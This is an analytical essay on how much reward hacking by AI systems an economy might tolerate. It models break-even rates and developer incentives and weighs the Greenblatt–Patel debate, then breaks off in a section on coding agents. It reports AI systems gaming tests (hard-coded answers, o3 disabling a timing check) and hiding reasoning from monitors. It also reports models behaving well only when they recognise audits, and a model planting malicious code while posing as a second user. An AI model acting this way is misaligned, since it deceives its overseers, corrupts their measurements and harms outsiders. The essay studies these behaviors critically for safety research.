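# How much reward hacking the economy would tolerate from AI systems

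## Reward hacking and the idea of a tolerable rate

Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score, or appears to succeed, in a way that the people who set the task did not want. The problem arises because people who train and test AI systems can seldom measure what they care about, so they measure a proxy that usually rises and falls with it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some common proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) for working code.

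An online shop might ask an AI system to write a program that calculates the sales tax on an order. Its engineers have prepared five tests, each consisting of an order and the correct tax. The system can write out the tax rules, or it can write a program that recognises those five orders and returns those five amounts. Both programs pass every test, but the second charges the wrong tax on almost every real order. Programmers call the second approach hard-coding the tests, and Rogero lists it among the ways current coding systems often cheat.

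Training can reinforce reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and the training procedure makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader scores only the proxy, so if hard-coded answers earn full marks, training reinforces hard-coding. Many of these systems now work as agents, which pursue a goal through a long series of steps on their own, editing files, running commands, browsing the web and sending messages. Reward hacking by a chatbot produces a bad answer, but an agent can also do damage along the way, such as deleting a database.

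In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, and their results are discouraging for developers who hope to prevent it by writing better proxies. They compare how a true reward and a proxy rank policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation. The pair is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with three rooms that its owner values equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, then cleaning the attic (one point, one clean room) outranks cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (no points, two clean rooms), so the proxy is hackable. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom causes no such reversal, but only because the example considers so few policies. When the policies include every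 way of choosing actions at random, with any probabilities, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and therefore scores every policy the same.

A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the ranking of even one pair of conceivable policies, whether or not any trained system ever finds them. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that some hacking will always be possible, but it doesn't show how much will occur. The hack rate measures that, as the share of tasks (or of test runs) in which a system reward hacks. With a rate, one can ask how high it can go before people stop using the system.

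### Three meanings of equilibrium

In August 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested that reward hacking might settle at a rate low enough for companies to keep deploying AI widely but high enough to keep causing severe incidents. If the rate rose too high, companies would make trade-offs to reduce it, while the remaining hacks could become more extreme.

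He told Dwarkesh Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode, that the equilibrium was "kind of unclear" and that this was "one possible outcome". Here and below, a severe incident is a reward hack that causes large or irreversible harm, such as a break-in or the loss of important data.

Greenblatt's remark conflates three ideas of equilibrium that may not coincide. When he speaks of a rate at which it "still makes sense to deploy", he is referring to the deployer, the firm or person that puts a model to work. Every deployer has a break-even rate of reward hacking, above which the expected losses from using AI exceed the gains.

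When he says that companies "make trade-offs to drive it down", he is describing a decision made by the developer, the company that trains the model. A developer can make a safety investment by giving up money, computing power or time to make hacks rarer or less harmful. At some point a further reduction would cost the developer more than it saves, so the developer stops, and the rate of hacking that remains is the chosen rate.

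Greenblatt also describes a "cat-and-mouse game", in which companies stamp out one kind of cheating and training turns up others. This contest may settle at some level too, but nobody picks that level, and it could move with every new model. (*Equilibrium* has yet another use in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), where it refers to the agent's own best course when its evaluators can check only part of the work.)

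The distinction matters because people can easily mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another. Firms' continued purchases of AI show that they think the rate of reward hacking is below their break-even rate. The purchases don't show that developers have spent as much on prevention as the harm would justify, or that the rate will stay where it is.

### The break-even rate

Let G be the deployer's gain from giving one task to the AI, before any losses from hacking. Let h be the hack rate. Every hack has an ordinary cost, c, which covers finding the problem, redoing the work and the value that the task failed to deliver. A small share of hacks, s, are severe, and each of those causes a further loss, L. The expected cost of one hack is then c + sL, and the expected net gain from one task is

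G − h(c + sL).

Setting this to zero gives the break-even rate:

h* = G / (c + sL).

In an example with invented numbers, a deployer gains $20 from each task, an ordinary hack costs $50, and one hack in 10,000 is severe and costs $1 million. The expected cost of a hack is $50 + $100 = $150, so the break-even rate is 20/150, or 13.3%. At that rate, 75,000 tasks produce 10,000 hacks, one of them severe. The deployer gains $1.5 million from the tasks and loses the same amount, $500,000 to ordinary hacks and $1 million to the severe one.

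In this example, even a system that cheats on one task in eight is still slightly profitable. But the break-even condition applies to each task, while the number of severe incidents depends on how many tasks there are. At a hack rate of 1%, far below break-even, an economy that gave AI a billion such tasks a day would have 1,000 severe incidents daily and still come out ahead. This is roughly the situation Greenblatt described.

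The calculation so far counts all losses, whoever bears them. In practice, some of the harm is an external cost, which falls on people who are neither the developer nor the deployer, such as a stranger whose data an agent exposes. If outsiders bear 80% of each severe loss, the deployer counts only $200,000 of the $1 million, its expected cost per hack drops to $70, and its break-even rate rises from 13.3% to 28.6%. At hack rates between those two figures, the deployer profits from using the system but society loses money overall. At a rate of 20%, for instance, the deployer gains $6 per task while outsiders lose $16.

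Severity changes the break-even rate much more. If a severe incident costs $100 million and all losses count, the expected cost of a hack is $10,050 and the break-even rate falls to 0.2%.

| Invented case | Expected cost of one hack | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of $1 million, all losses count | $150 | 13.3% |
| Severe loss of $1 million, 80% falls on outsiders, deployer's own view | $70 | 28.6% |
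| Severe loss of $100 million, all losses count | $10,050 | 0.2% |
| Severe loss of $100 million, 80% falls on outsiders, deployer's own view | $2,050 | 1.0% |

A falling hack rate is therefore weak evidence of falling harm unless the change in severity is also known. If developers cut the rate from 10% to 1% while the loss from a severe incident rises a hundredfold, the expected loss per task rises from $15 to about $100, but anyone watching only the rate would report a tenfold improvement. Greenblatt raised this combination later in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, imagining a world in which incidents "go down in frequency but increase in severity" and governments decide they can tolerate this.

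In *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of the time AI assistance saves, Lijo (2026) takes the error rate as given and uses the same inequality to find how much time an error can take to deal with before the tool stops saving time overall. This limit is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

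*CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for delivery robots, gives break-even rates for several kinds of failure, each calculated as if the others cost nothing. A run brings in $3.49, and refunds and lost revenue would cancel out those earnings if the robot failed to deliver on half its runs, through timeouts or calls for human help. The break-even rate for spoiled food is 9.8% of runs. For contact with pedestrians, the rate depends on the injury: 3.7% for the mildest grade, 0.52% for the next and 0.12% for the one after that. A single "failure rate" for such a robot would be close to useless, since the tolerable rate varies about four-hundredfold with the kind of failure.

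For AI agents, severity also depends on where they work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly when it migrates a company's live software, and catastrophic in a regulated financial process. Each use therefore has its own break-even rate, and no single rate holds for a model or for the economy. A rate measured on coding exercises applies to a bank only if someone supplies the bank's own values of s and L.

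Those numbers are hard to get. In the model of *Removable Defects* (2026), a specialist earns a small gain on every task within its competence and suffers a huge loss on a rare task outside it if a detector fails to flag the danger. The expected loss is the product of how often dangerous tasks arrive, how often the detector misses one and how much a miss costs. The paper warns that "tail frequencies", which here means how often such rare tasks arrive, "are exactly what history gets wrong". According to a rule of thumb in Lijo, being 95% confident that something happens less often than some small rate requires about three divided by that rate in cases where it didn't happen. Establishing that fewer than one hack in 10,000 is severe would therefore require examining some 30,000 hacks and finding none that were severe. At a hack rate of 1%, those hacks would be spread over three million tasks.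 Few deployers will ever have such a record, and the model would have changed by the time they did.

*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) argues that people who evaluate automation look at the worst outcome and ignore the average, because the benefits of agents build up gradually over many successes while the harms are abrupt and hard to reverse. If so, a better average does nothing for adoption while a catastrophe remains plausible, and the tolerable rate for important tasks is in effect zero. That may well describe a bank's core ledger. It fits less well with the article's own examples, such as an agent that deleted a production database, because someone had to give the agent that access. Caution of this sort probably keeps agents out of some work and has little effect elsewhere. It also protects only against losses that the deployer expects to bear, since it gives a firm no particular reason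 to consider the worst outcome for anyone else.

### The rate that developers choose

A break-even rate is an upper limit on the tolerable rate of reward hacking. Developers have a reason to go below it because customers pay more for a model that hacks less. How far below they go depends on what prevention costs and who bears the losses.

Let x be the developer's spending on safety in a year, N the number of tasks that its models perform, and h(x) the hack rate that results. Total losses are N h(x)(c + sL). The developer bears only a share f of them, through refunds, lost customers, damages and harm to its name. It therefore chooses x to minimise

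x + f N h(x)(c + sL).

To go further one needs a shape for h(x). A simple one is h(x) = a/x, where a is a constant: doubling the spending halves the rate, and no finite sum brings it to zero. Setting the derivative of the developer's costs to zero gives

x = √(f N a (c + sL)), and so h = √(a / (f N (c + sL))).

A developer's spending is proportional to the square root of f, the share of the losses it bears, and its hack rate is inversely proportional to that square root. A developer that bears a quarter of the losses therefore spends half as much as one that bears them all, and its hack rate is twice as high.

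Suppose the expected cost per hack is still $150, the models perform 100 million tasks a year, and a is $1.5 million. A developer that bore every loss would spend $150 million and reach a rate of 1%, leaving $150 million of losses and a total cost of $300 million. A developer that bore a quarter of the losses would spend $75 million and stop at 2%, which would double the losses to $300 million and raise the total cost to $375 million. That developer would pay $150 million, including its share of the losses, instead of the $187.5 million it would pay if it spent enough to reach 1%. It would save $37.5 million, but everyone else would lose an additional $112.5 million.

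This is a textbook example of the gap between private cost, which the decision-maker pays, and social cost, which also includes what everyone else pays. Both rates are far below the 13.3% at which the work would stop being worth doing, so deployment continues. Severe incidents rise from 100 to 200 a year, and no one who could reduce them has a financial reason to spend more on doing so. The rate the market will tolerate can therefore be well above the rate that would cost society least.

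Some of the loss returns to the developer even without legal intervention. A deployer that loses money to hacks can switch supplier or demand a discount, but outsiders have no contract to renegotiate. If deployers passed all their losses back to the developer and outsiders passed back none, then under the earlier split, with 80% of severe losses falling on outsiders, f would be 70/150, or about 47%, and the chosen rate would be about 1.5%. Courts, regulators and insurers would have to bring f closer to one.

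The same formula shows how sensible choices can lower the hack rate while harm grows. If the severe loss rises from $1 million to $100 million, the developer that bears every loss raises its spending from $150 million to about $1.2 billion, and the hack rate drops from 1% to 0.12%. Yet the expected loss per task rises from $1.50 to about $12. Growth in use has a similar effect. With four times as many tasks, the chosen rate halves, but the number of hacks doubles.

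For any curve with diminishing returns, a developer that bears less of the loss spends less, but the size of the effect depends on the curve assumed. If the rate fell with the square of spending, a developer bearing a quarter of the losses would settle at about 2.5 times the full-cost rate. If it fell with the square root, the developer would settle at about 1.6 times that rate. No one has measured the curve, so the doubling is best read as an illustration.

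Deployers also choose how hard to check the work. Lijo models a worker who searches an AI system's draft for errors, with the chance of missing an error falling exponentially with time spent checking. A worker who balances checking time against the time lost later to missed errors lets errors through at a fixed rate. That rate is the average time to find an error, divided by the difference between the time lost to a missed error and the time needed to repair a caught one. If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and a missed one takes up 600, the rate is about 0.85%. As long as the AI system errs more often than that, improving it shortens the checking but leaves the delivered work just as faulty. The result is exact only if the search is exponential; under other assumptions it holds roughly or fails.

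Lijo's model covers errors in general, but reward hacks fit it awkwardly because they look better than they are, like the hard-coded tax program that passes all its tests. If hacks take ten times as long to find as honest mistakes, the rate that a sensible worker lets through rises tenfold, to 8.5%. Work that looks good also makes people trust the system that produced it. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI reviewer check draft briefs that contained nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer was told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it really did, it checked seven fewer figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. The experiment used one model with costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't measure how people behave, but the mechanism is plausible.

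### A loss that a market already tolerates

The payment card market has settled at a fraud rate above zero. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, fraud took 0.033% of the value of payments on European cards in 2024, or €1.3 billion. Banks could reduce that by demanding more proof of identity at every purchase, but some customers would abandon their purchases. Who bears the loss depends on the rules. Cardholders and other users bore 38% of it overall, but as little as 12% in some countries and more than 87% in others. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, published in December 2025, covers only debit cards from large banks, so its rates are not comparable with the European ones. Fraud losses on those cards rose from 7.8 basis points (hundredths of a percent)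 of transaction value in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, while the share absorbed by the issuing banks fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. The banks' own losses therefore hardly changed, going from about 4.7 basis points to 5.0, while the losses of merchants and cardholders quadrupled, from about 3.1 to 12.6. This is consistent with banks managing the part of the loss that they bear, but it doesn't prove it, since the Federal Reserve attributes much of the growth in merchants' share to online shopping, where merchants have always borne more of the fraud. Cards are also an easier case than most, because one fraudulent payment can take only so much money and a bank sees millions of them a year, so it knows its own values of s and L about as well as anyone can.

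### When the rate will not stay put

Both formulas assume that the hack rate changes only with spending, which Greenblatt's cat-and-mouse game puts in doubt. In the developer's problem, the constant a measures how hard hacking is to prevent, and it could rise if a more capable model can get a high score in ways its predecessor could not. If a quadruples from one generation of models to the next, the developer doubles its spending and still chooses twice the hack rate, even though nobody's incentives have changed. Cheaper methods of prevention tend to lower the rate.

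The curve may also not be smooth. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which training at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A developer on such a curve could spend steadily, see steady results, and then lose most of them at once. The developer also may not know its real rate of hacking. Rogero reports that when developers train a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning, the model can learn to disguise the reasoning and keep hacking. The measured rate then falls further than the real one, and a developer that minimises its costs using the measured rate will stop spending too soon. The studies that Rogero collects give conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more often.

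## Greenblatt's argument and Patel's objections

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, spent much of the interview asking Greenblatt whether AI systems will soon automate AI research. They then discussed whether the cheating in today's models could eventually lead to AI systems taking control of the world from people. Greenblatt thinks it could, and Patel doubts it. Greenblatt's remark about an equilibrium was part of his account of the years before any takeover, and one can judge how much reward hacking would be tolerable without settling the larger dispute.

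### How the rate could fall while the worst cases grow worse

Greenblatt's argument starts from the premise that cheating makes an AI system less useful, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce it. He expects them to build better detectors and train their models against whatever the detectors find. He also expects them to train on real work. For example, if a model does a bad job for an engineer inside an AI company, the company can turn that task into a training exercise, with a marking scheme based on what the engineer wanted. That developers try to reduce cheating is uncontroversial. How much they already train on real work is less clear, and Greenblatt presents such training as something one might imagine.

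Detectors miss some hacks, and a hack that nobody catches earns the same reward as honest work. Training therefore discourages only the hacks that people notice and reinforces the rest. When a company discovers a hack months later and trains against it, the hacks that still earn reward are the ones that stay hidden longer and survive closer inspection.

There is decent evidence that training reinforces behavior nobody meant to reward. Rogero recounts a harmless case from OpenAI, which had built a reward model (an AI system that scores another system's outputs) to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, OpenAI trained further models on some of the resulting text, and the habit spread through several versions.

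There is also some evidence that checking works less well when a system is working to pass the check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt described running Anthropic's models on long, difficult projects. Having separate AI reviewers inspect the work helped a good deal. But when the system doing a project used periodic reviews to decide what to do next, the final reviewers seemed to judge the project's quality somewhat less well. Greenblatt suspected that work shaped to satisfy one reviewer also tends to satisfy another. This is one user's impression, based on unusually demanding work.

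The next and most conjectural step in the argument is that the surviving hacks become more severe. A hack can be hard to detect and still do little damage, as when a model skips a tedious check and nobody finds out. For the harm to grow, models must also gain abilities and access that let them do more damage, and must use these to cheat in ways that training never directly rewarded.

Patel had taken comfort from the idea that training reinforces only the particular tricks that earned reward, so a trick that never came up in training should stay rare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, was consistent with this idea, since its typical hack was to hard-code the answers to tests. Greenblatt replied that some models also learn a general tendency to pursue a high apparent score, and that this tendency has been appearing in situations less and less like those in training.

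He gave an example from tests of Mythos, a later Anthropic model, by the UK's AI Security Institute. As he understood it, the model was attacking a practice network and tried to tamper with a piece of public software to help the attack. It proposed a change that fixed a problem in the software but also contained malicious code. When the volunteer who maintained the software objected, the model opened a second account and posed as another user to vouch for the change. The volunteer still refused. Greenblatt guessed that most such behavior would turn out to resemble something in training, so the case shows a wider range of cheating but not how wide that range can become.

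### A forecast that half failed

Greenblatt says he formed his expectations in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 would cheat blatantly and then cheat again when a user asked them to fix it. He expected such behavior to become rarer fairly quickly while the worst examples became more extreme. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said this had roughly happened, with a recent exception. The model card (the technical description that a developer publishes with a model) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to him to show an increase in several kinds of misbehavior over GPT-5.5, which he attributed to reinforcement learning. He had also expected incidents like those in the British tests to be rarer by then.

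The rise in hack rates counts against the forecast that rates will fall, but not against the forecast that severity will increase, since the 2026 incidents were more serious than hard-coded tests. If rates can climb from one model to the next while developers are trying to lower them, the combination of falling rates and rising severity is at best a tendency, which can reverse for at least a model generation. The rise also doesn't show whether developers will respond by spending more, as the idea of an equilibrium requires.

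In an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that by April 2027 the overselling and cheating he had seen from AI models would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using them. He gave a 45% chance that these behaviors would almost vanish. Both forecasts applied to tasks about as hard for the models of the day as those he was setting when he wrote the essay. He thought it very likely that similar behavior would persist on work that even experts struggle to check.

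Greenblatt writes in the essay that at the beginning of 2025 he thought reward hacking might become frequent and flagrant, in ways people could often spot afterwards but not eliminate. By April 2026 he thought the more likely problem, by the time AI systems fully automate AI research, was poor work that looks good, in fields where quality is hard to judge. Losses from such work would seldom make the news, and a deployer could tolerate a high rate of them because it didn't know about them.

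### Whether punishment teaches honesty

Patel's first objection was that training against detected cheating could teach a model either to cheat where nobody is looking or not to cheat. Parents punish children for the misdeeds they discover, and most children grow up reasonably honest instead of waiting until their parents are too old to resist.

Greenblatt answered that evolution gave children social instincts, which AI systems lack, and that no child is rewarded for successful cheating nearly as many times as an AI system can be. Patel pointed out that developers can also do far more to correct a model than parents can to correct a child. Developers can place millions of copies of a model in situations that tempt them to steal, and then adjust the model directly. Greenblatt conceded that developers had these extra tools and that it was unclear whether they would outweigh the differences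 he had described. He relied instead on his experience that AI systems were more likely than his human colleagues to pretend they had finished a job.

Patel suspected that this was a lack of ability, like a teenager bluffing through work that is too hard. Greenblatt's reply is partly persuasive. A system that merely lacked the ability could say that it was struggling, but the systems he used tended to imply success. He added that the problem is worst on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, because on easier tasks the simplest way to score well is to do the work.

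A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that an honest success scores one point and an honest failure scores zero, while a hack scores one point if it goes unnoticed and loses one if a detector catches it. If the detector catches 30% of hacks, hacking scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so it does better than honest work only on tasks where an honest attempt would succeed less than 40% of the time. If the detector catches 45%, hacking averages 0.1 points and does better only where an honest attempt would succeed less than 10% of the time. At 50%, hacking averages zero and never does better than honest work. Heavier penalties have a similar effect. If a detected hack loses nine points, catching 10% of hacks is enough to bring the average to zero. But no penalty discourages a kind of hack that the detector never catches.

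Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more general analysis of incentives. Baum argues that training can favor systems that treat a safety rule as an obstacle when breaking the rule still increases their reward after penalties.

Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on people consistently missing whole categories of hack. It also depends on how much punishing the detected hacks discourages those in the missed categories, which a calculation of incentives can't determine. A model punished for a hundred kinds of cheating might well become averse to cheating in general. When Patel pressed him on this, Greenblatt said that punishment "generalizes some" and that the question was whether this would outweigh all the undetected cases. He also conceded that a model might learn to cheat only in a few narrow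 situations, which could be harmless in practice.

The limited experimental evidence leans towards Greenblatt. The 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that models can learn to disguise their reasoning from a monitor, and that the hack rate fell only slightly in an OpenAI experiment on this. It also cites an Anthropic study as some evidence that training against easy hacks is not enough to remove harder ones.

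It also proposes a more direct test. Researchers would use a weaker and a stronger AI system as evaluators, classifying hacks that both can detect as easy and hacks that only the stronger one can detect as hard. They would then train a model against only the easy hacks and check whether the hard ones became rarer. Patel's view implies that they would, while Greenblatt's implies that many would survive or take subtler forms. A clear result, repeated on large models, would be better evidence about this step than any analogy with children.

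### What improving audits can show

Patel also cited a trend in Anthropic's audits, which place each new model in many invented situations where it could misbehave, such as a coding task with an easy way to cheat. He said developers had increased reinforcement learning from a negligible share of training to what he guessed was half of the computing power, and models had meanwhile become less willing to misbehave in the audits, though not at every step. If reinforcement learning encourages cheating, one would expect them to have become more willing.

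Greenblatt suspected that the models recognised most of the audits as tests. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to be watching would produce the same improving scores as one that had become honest. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which is a behaviour, from reward-seeking, in which a model decides what to do by working out what would earn high reward. A model can seek reward without hacking. For example, it might notice that it could hard-code some tests and refrain only because a grader would probably catch it. Its hack rate on that task would be zero, but this would not show how it would behave without the grader.

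Greenblatt also complained that as models improve, a fixed set of audit tasks becomes easy for them, while the cheating moves to harder tasks that the set doesn't contain. Developers also work to raise the scores they publish, so the scores may improve faster than the behavior does. In the April essay he reported that two Claude models whose documentation suggested very good behavior had often misled him in practice. He admitted that his use was far from typical. A deployer whose staff give a model ordinary programming tasks and follow its work closely would probably be misled much less often, and the audits may be a fair guide for that deployer.

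Patel asked how anyone could falsify a theory on which improving results mean growing danger. Greenblatt denied holding such a theory, saying that worsening scores would worry him more than improving ones. This answers the crude form of the objection, but his forecast is still hard to falsify, because it allows for a falling hack rate, and he became more worried when the rate rose instead. Evidence against the forecast would have to show that the worst incidents became no more severe over several generations of more capable models, working at the limit of their abilities with real access to other people's systems. Nobody has that evidence yet, and it would take years to collect.

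### Crashes without a takeover

Patel did not see why even extreme reward hacking should end in a takeover. He imagined an AI system running a company and told to maximise this quarter's profits. It might inflate the earnings, and six months later the company might collapse as Enron, an American energy firm, did in 2001 after an accounting fraud. To him, many such cases would be "the equivalent of flash crashes happening all through the economy".

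Greenblatt agreed that such incidents would occur, and at this point introduced the idea of an equilibrium. Patel's objection therefore doesn't contradict the claim about tolerable rates, because Greenblatt was describing an economy that suffers repeated crashes and keeps using the systems that cause them.

Going from there to a takeover requires several more steps, all conjectural. Patel asked why a system that wanted a high score wouldn't break into its developer's servers, award itself the score and stop. Greenblatt replied that developers would respond to such break-ins by hardening their servers and training against that trick, which might favor systems with longer plans. If taking control became easy, a system might also do it just to keep its options open. He put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040, from all causes, at around 35 or 40%.

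Patel was not convinced that billions of separate AI instances would join in a conspiracy. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), another essay from Greenblatt's own organisation, Redwood Research, gives him some support. It argues that systems that want to do well in training and testing are safer in several ways than systems that secretly share a long-term goal. An instance that cares only about the reward for its current task has little reason to help another instance and would readily report it for a reward. Such systems also often take little to satisfy and tend to give themselves away.

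But the essay warns that their misbehavior may "never be incriminating enough to substantially increase caution". A developer could know that its models cheat, see each incident as tolerable, and never reach a point at which stopping seemed justified. The equilibrium could therefore arise without the companies concealing anything. The essay describes its analysis as speculative, and Greenblatt commented on drafts, so it isn't independent confirmation of his view.

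### Whether disasters would bring a halt

Patel's last objection was that society would not tolerate reward hacking for long. He argued that well before any takeover, disasters would cost billions of dollars, then tens and hundreds of billions, and people would die. He imagined the reaction if an AI system killed 1,000 people to raise a company's quarterly profits. He hoped that governments would then insist on a real solution before letting development continue.

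Greenblatt thought it plausible that people would demand a real solution. He said the outcome would then depend on how much that solution cost and how much competition discouraged anyone from paying for it. He described a scenario in which the United States and Chinese governments have both seen alarming incidents and know that the fixes so far have not removed the cause. But they are in a race, the arguments about AI takeover are complicated, and the incidents are becoming less frequent even as they become more severe. Each government concludes that the situation is bad but manageable, and carries on until it is too late.

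This is a scenario, and Greenblatt offered no evidence that governments would reason this way. It still deserves serious attention because it doesn't require anyone to be careless. If one state stops, it takes on all the disadvantages of stopping, while the other gets much of the benefit from the reduced danger and may also take the lead. Both might therefore continue even if each would prefer that both stop, and they could cite the falling number of incidents as a respectable reason. An agreement that each side could verify would change these incentives.

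In another version, companies would appear to have solved the problem by training away the reward hacking that people had noticed, but its cause would remain. Greenblatt said that outsiders could not currently rule this out, because AI companies publish too little about how they deal with reward hacking for anyone to tell a lasting fix from a superficial one.

He also conceded that it was "pretty plausible" that mundane measures would be enough: spending time on the problems, checking that the fixes had worked, running many tests and letting outsiders verify the results. These measures would be expensive and slow development, and they might require some targeted government intervention. He feared that in the rush nobody would take them, and compared the prospect to the mishandling of COVID-19. If he is right, severe incidents would persist more because of choices about spending than because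 of technological limits.

The events of 2026 are only a weak test of whether alarming incidents bring a halt. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, helped to investigate the July breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. She told Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*, that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Anthropic said, in a statement quoted in *anthropic has some alignment problems*, that most of its reinforcement learning had resumed but some high-risk exercises remained paused until staff could review them. This was a substantial response, though well short of the halt Patel hopes for. His prediction remains untested, however, because he was talking about much larger disasters.

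By the end of the interview, Patel accepted that reward hacking could continue for longer than he had thought and have "extremely destructive effects on society". This left the two men fairly close on the economic part of the argument. Patel still didn't consider a takeover especially likely.

### Can companies be left to fix it?

A more optimistic view is that the market will deal with much of the problem unaided. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* presents this argument, although its author favors more outside research. Developers have strong reasons to reduce hacking because it makes models less usable and interferes with further reinforcement learning. The essay replies that some developers may settle for quick fixes that remove visible hacking but leave the kinds that are harder to detect.

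In April, Greenblatt took a position between the two, arguing that commercial incentives would not solve the problem but "might help a bunch". If the companies collect better marking data only for profitable, easily verified work, cheating could decline there and continue everywhere else. If they instead find general methods that make a model try honestly at every task, the benefits would spread to work that nobody can check well, provided the model isn't already scheming against the companies.

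The optimistic view is strongest where the customer both notices the hack and bears the loss. Market pressure could therefore produce the pattern Greenblatt predicts, in which everyday hacks that annoy customers become less common, while hacks that stay hidden or harm other people change much less.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, also expects ordinary fixes to help for a limited time. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that removing reward hacks and building better graders would be useful for the next few generations of models. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) under control.

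The economist Daron Acemoglu objects to the widespread use of these models in their present state. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu 2026) compares them to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes, and says people should not rely on them until they are roadworthy. Acemoglu suspects that developers cause the problem by repeatedly retraining one large model to score well on narrow measures for coding, law or mathematics, with each round distorting its behavior elsewhere, though he admits nobody can know this for sure. He proposes using simpler measures that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined kinds of work.

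Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control, so he is closer to Patel than to Greenblatt on takeover. He is stricter than either on deployment. His advice is about what firms ought to do, and a firm whose own losses are below its break-even rate would give up profits by following it. The advice is therefore easiest to defend when much of the harm falls on outsiders, but that is also when firms are least likely to follow it without legal or financial pressure.

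Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, is more pessimistic than Greenblatt, who believes competent execution could be enough. Mowshowitz believes that disaster is the default and that the usual corrections make matters worse, because each round makes the problem subtler and more insidious. He thinks a way out may exist, but that people would have to look for it actively, and that mistakes help mainly by showing how bad the situation is. In August 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he argued that modest prudence may not be enough and that developers need to pace their work on the most advanced models.

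If Mowshowitz is right, a low hack rate would not be an equilibrium, because the corrections that lowered it would also make the remaining hacks harder to find. Patel's question about falsification applies more strongly to this view than to Greenblatt's, because a quiet year would fit it as well as a year of disasters. The experiment with easy and hard hacks would help test this view too. If training against the easy hacks reliably removed the hard ones, it would be difficult to maintain that correction only makes the problem harder to detect.

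## Coding agents: how often they cheat, what they gain and what they cost

Greenblatt and Patel argued mostly from experience and analogy. Coding agents offer firmer evidence, because their software usually records every command they run, and researchers have searched thousands of these records for cheating. Agents also already write a large share of the code that businesses use. Coding is therefore the best source of numbers for the break-even formula, although some of the most important ones are missing.

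### Cheating in the models of 2025

In April 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had reward hacked in 1% to 2% of its task attempts. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), published two months later, showed that the rate varied widely between tasks. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it hacked in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate, and on one of those tasks it hacked in every run. METR thought the rate might be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, which made the program easier to bypass. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

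In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, so o3 wrote a program that found this answer and returned it. The program also switched off the step needed to measure its real running time, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

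Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. In a table that Rogero reproduces from METR's work, o3 planned to hack one task in 80% of runs. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat" and rose to 95% when it asked for methods that the task's designer would have intended. METR ran each version of the prompt only 20 times, so the increase amounts to three runs.

METR noticed similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet but considered the hacks from that period fairly harmless because they were blatant and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

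### Gray Swan's comparison of current models

The best public comparison of current models comes from the security company Gray Swan, which publishes results from its own safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has run 20 models through 25 scenarios and scores each model by its average cheating rate across them. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

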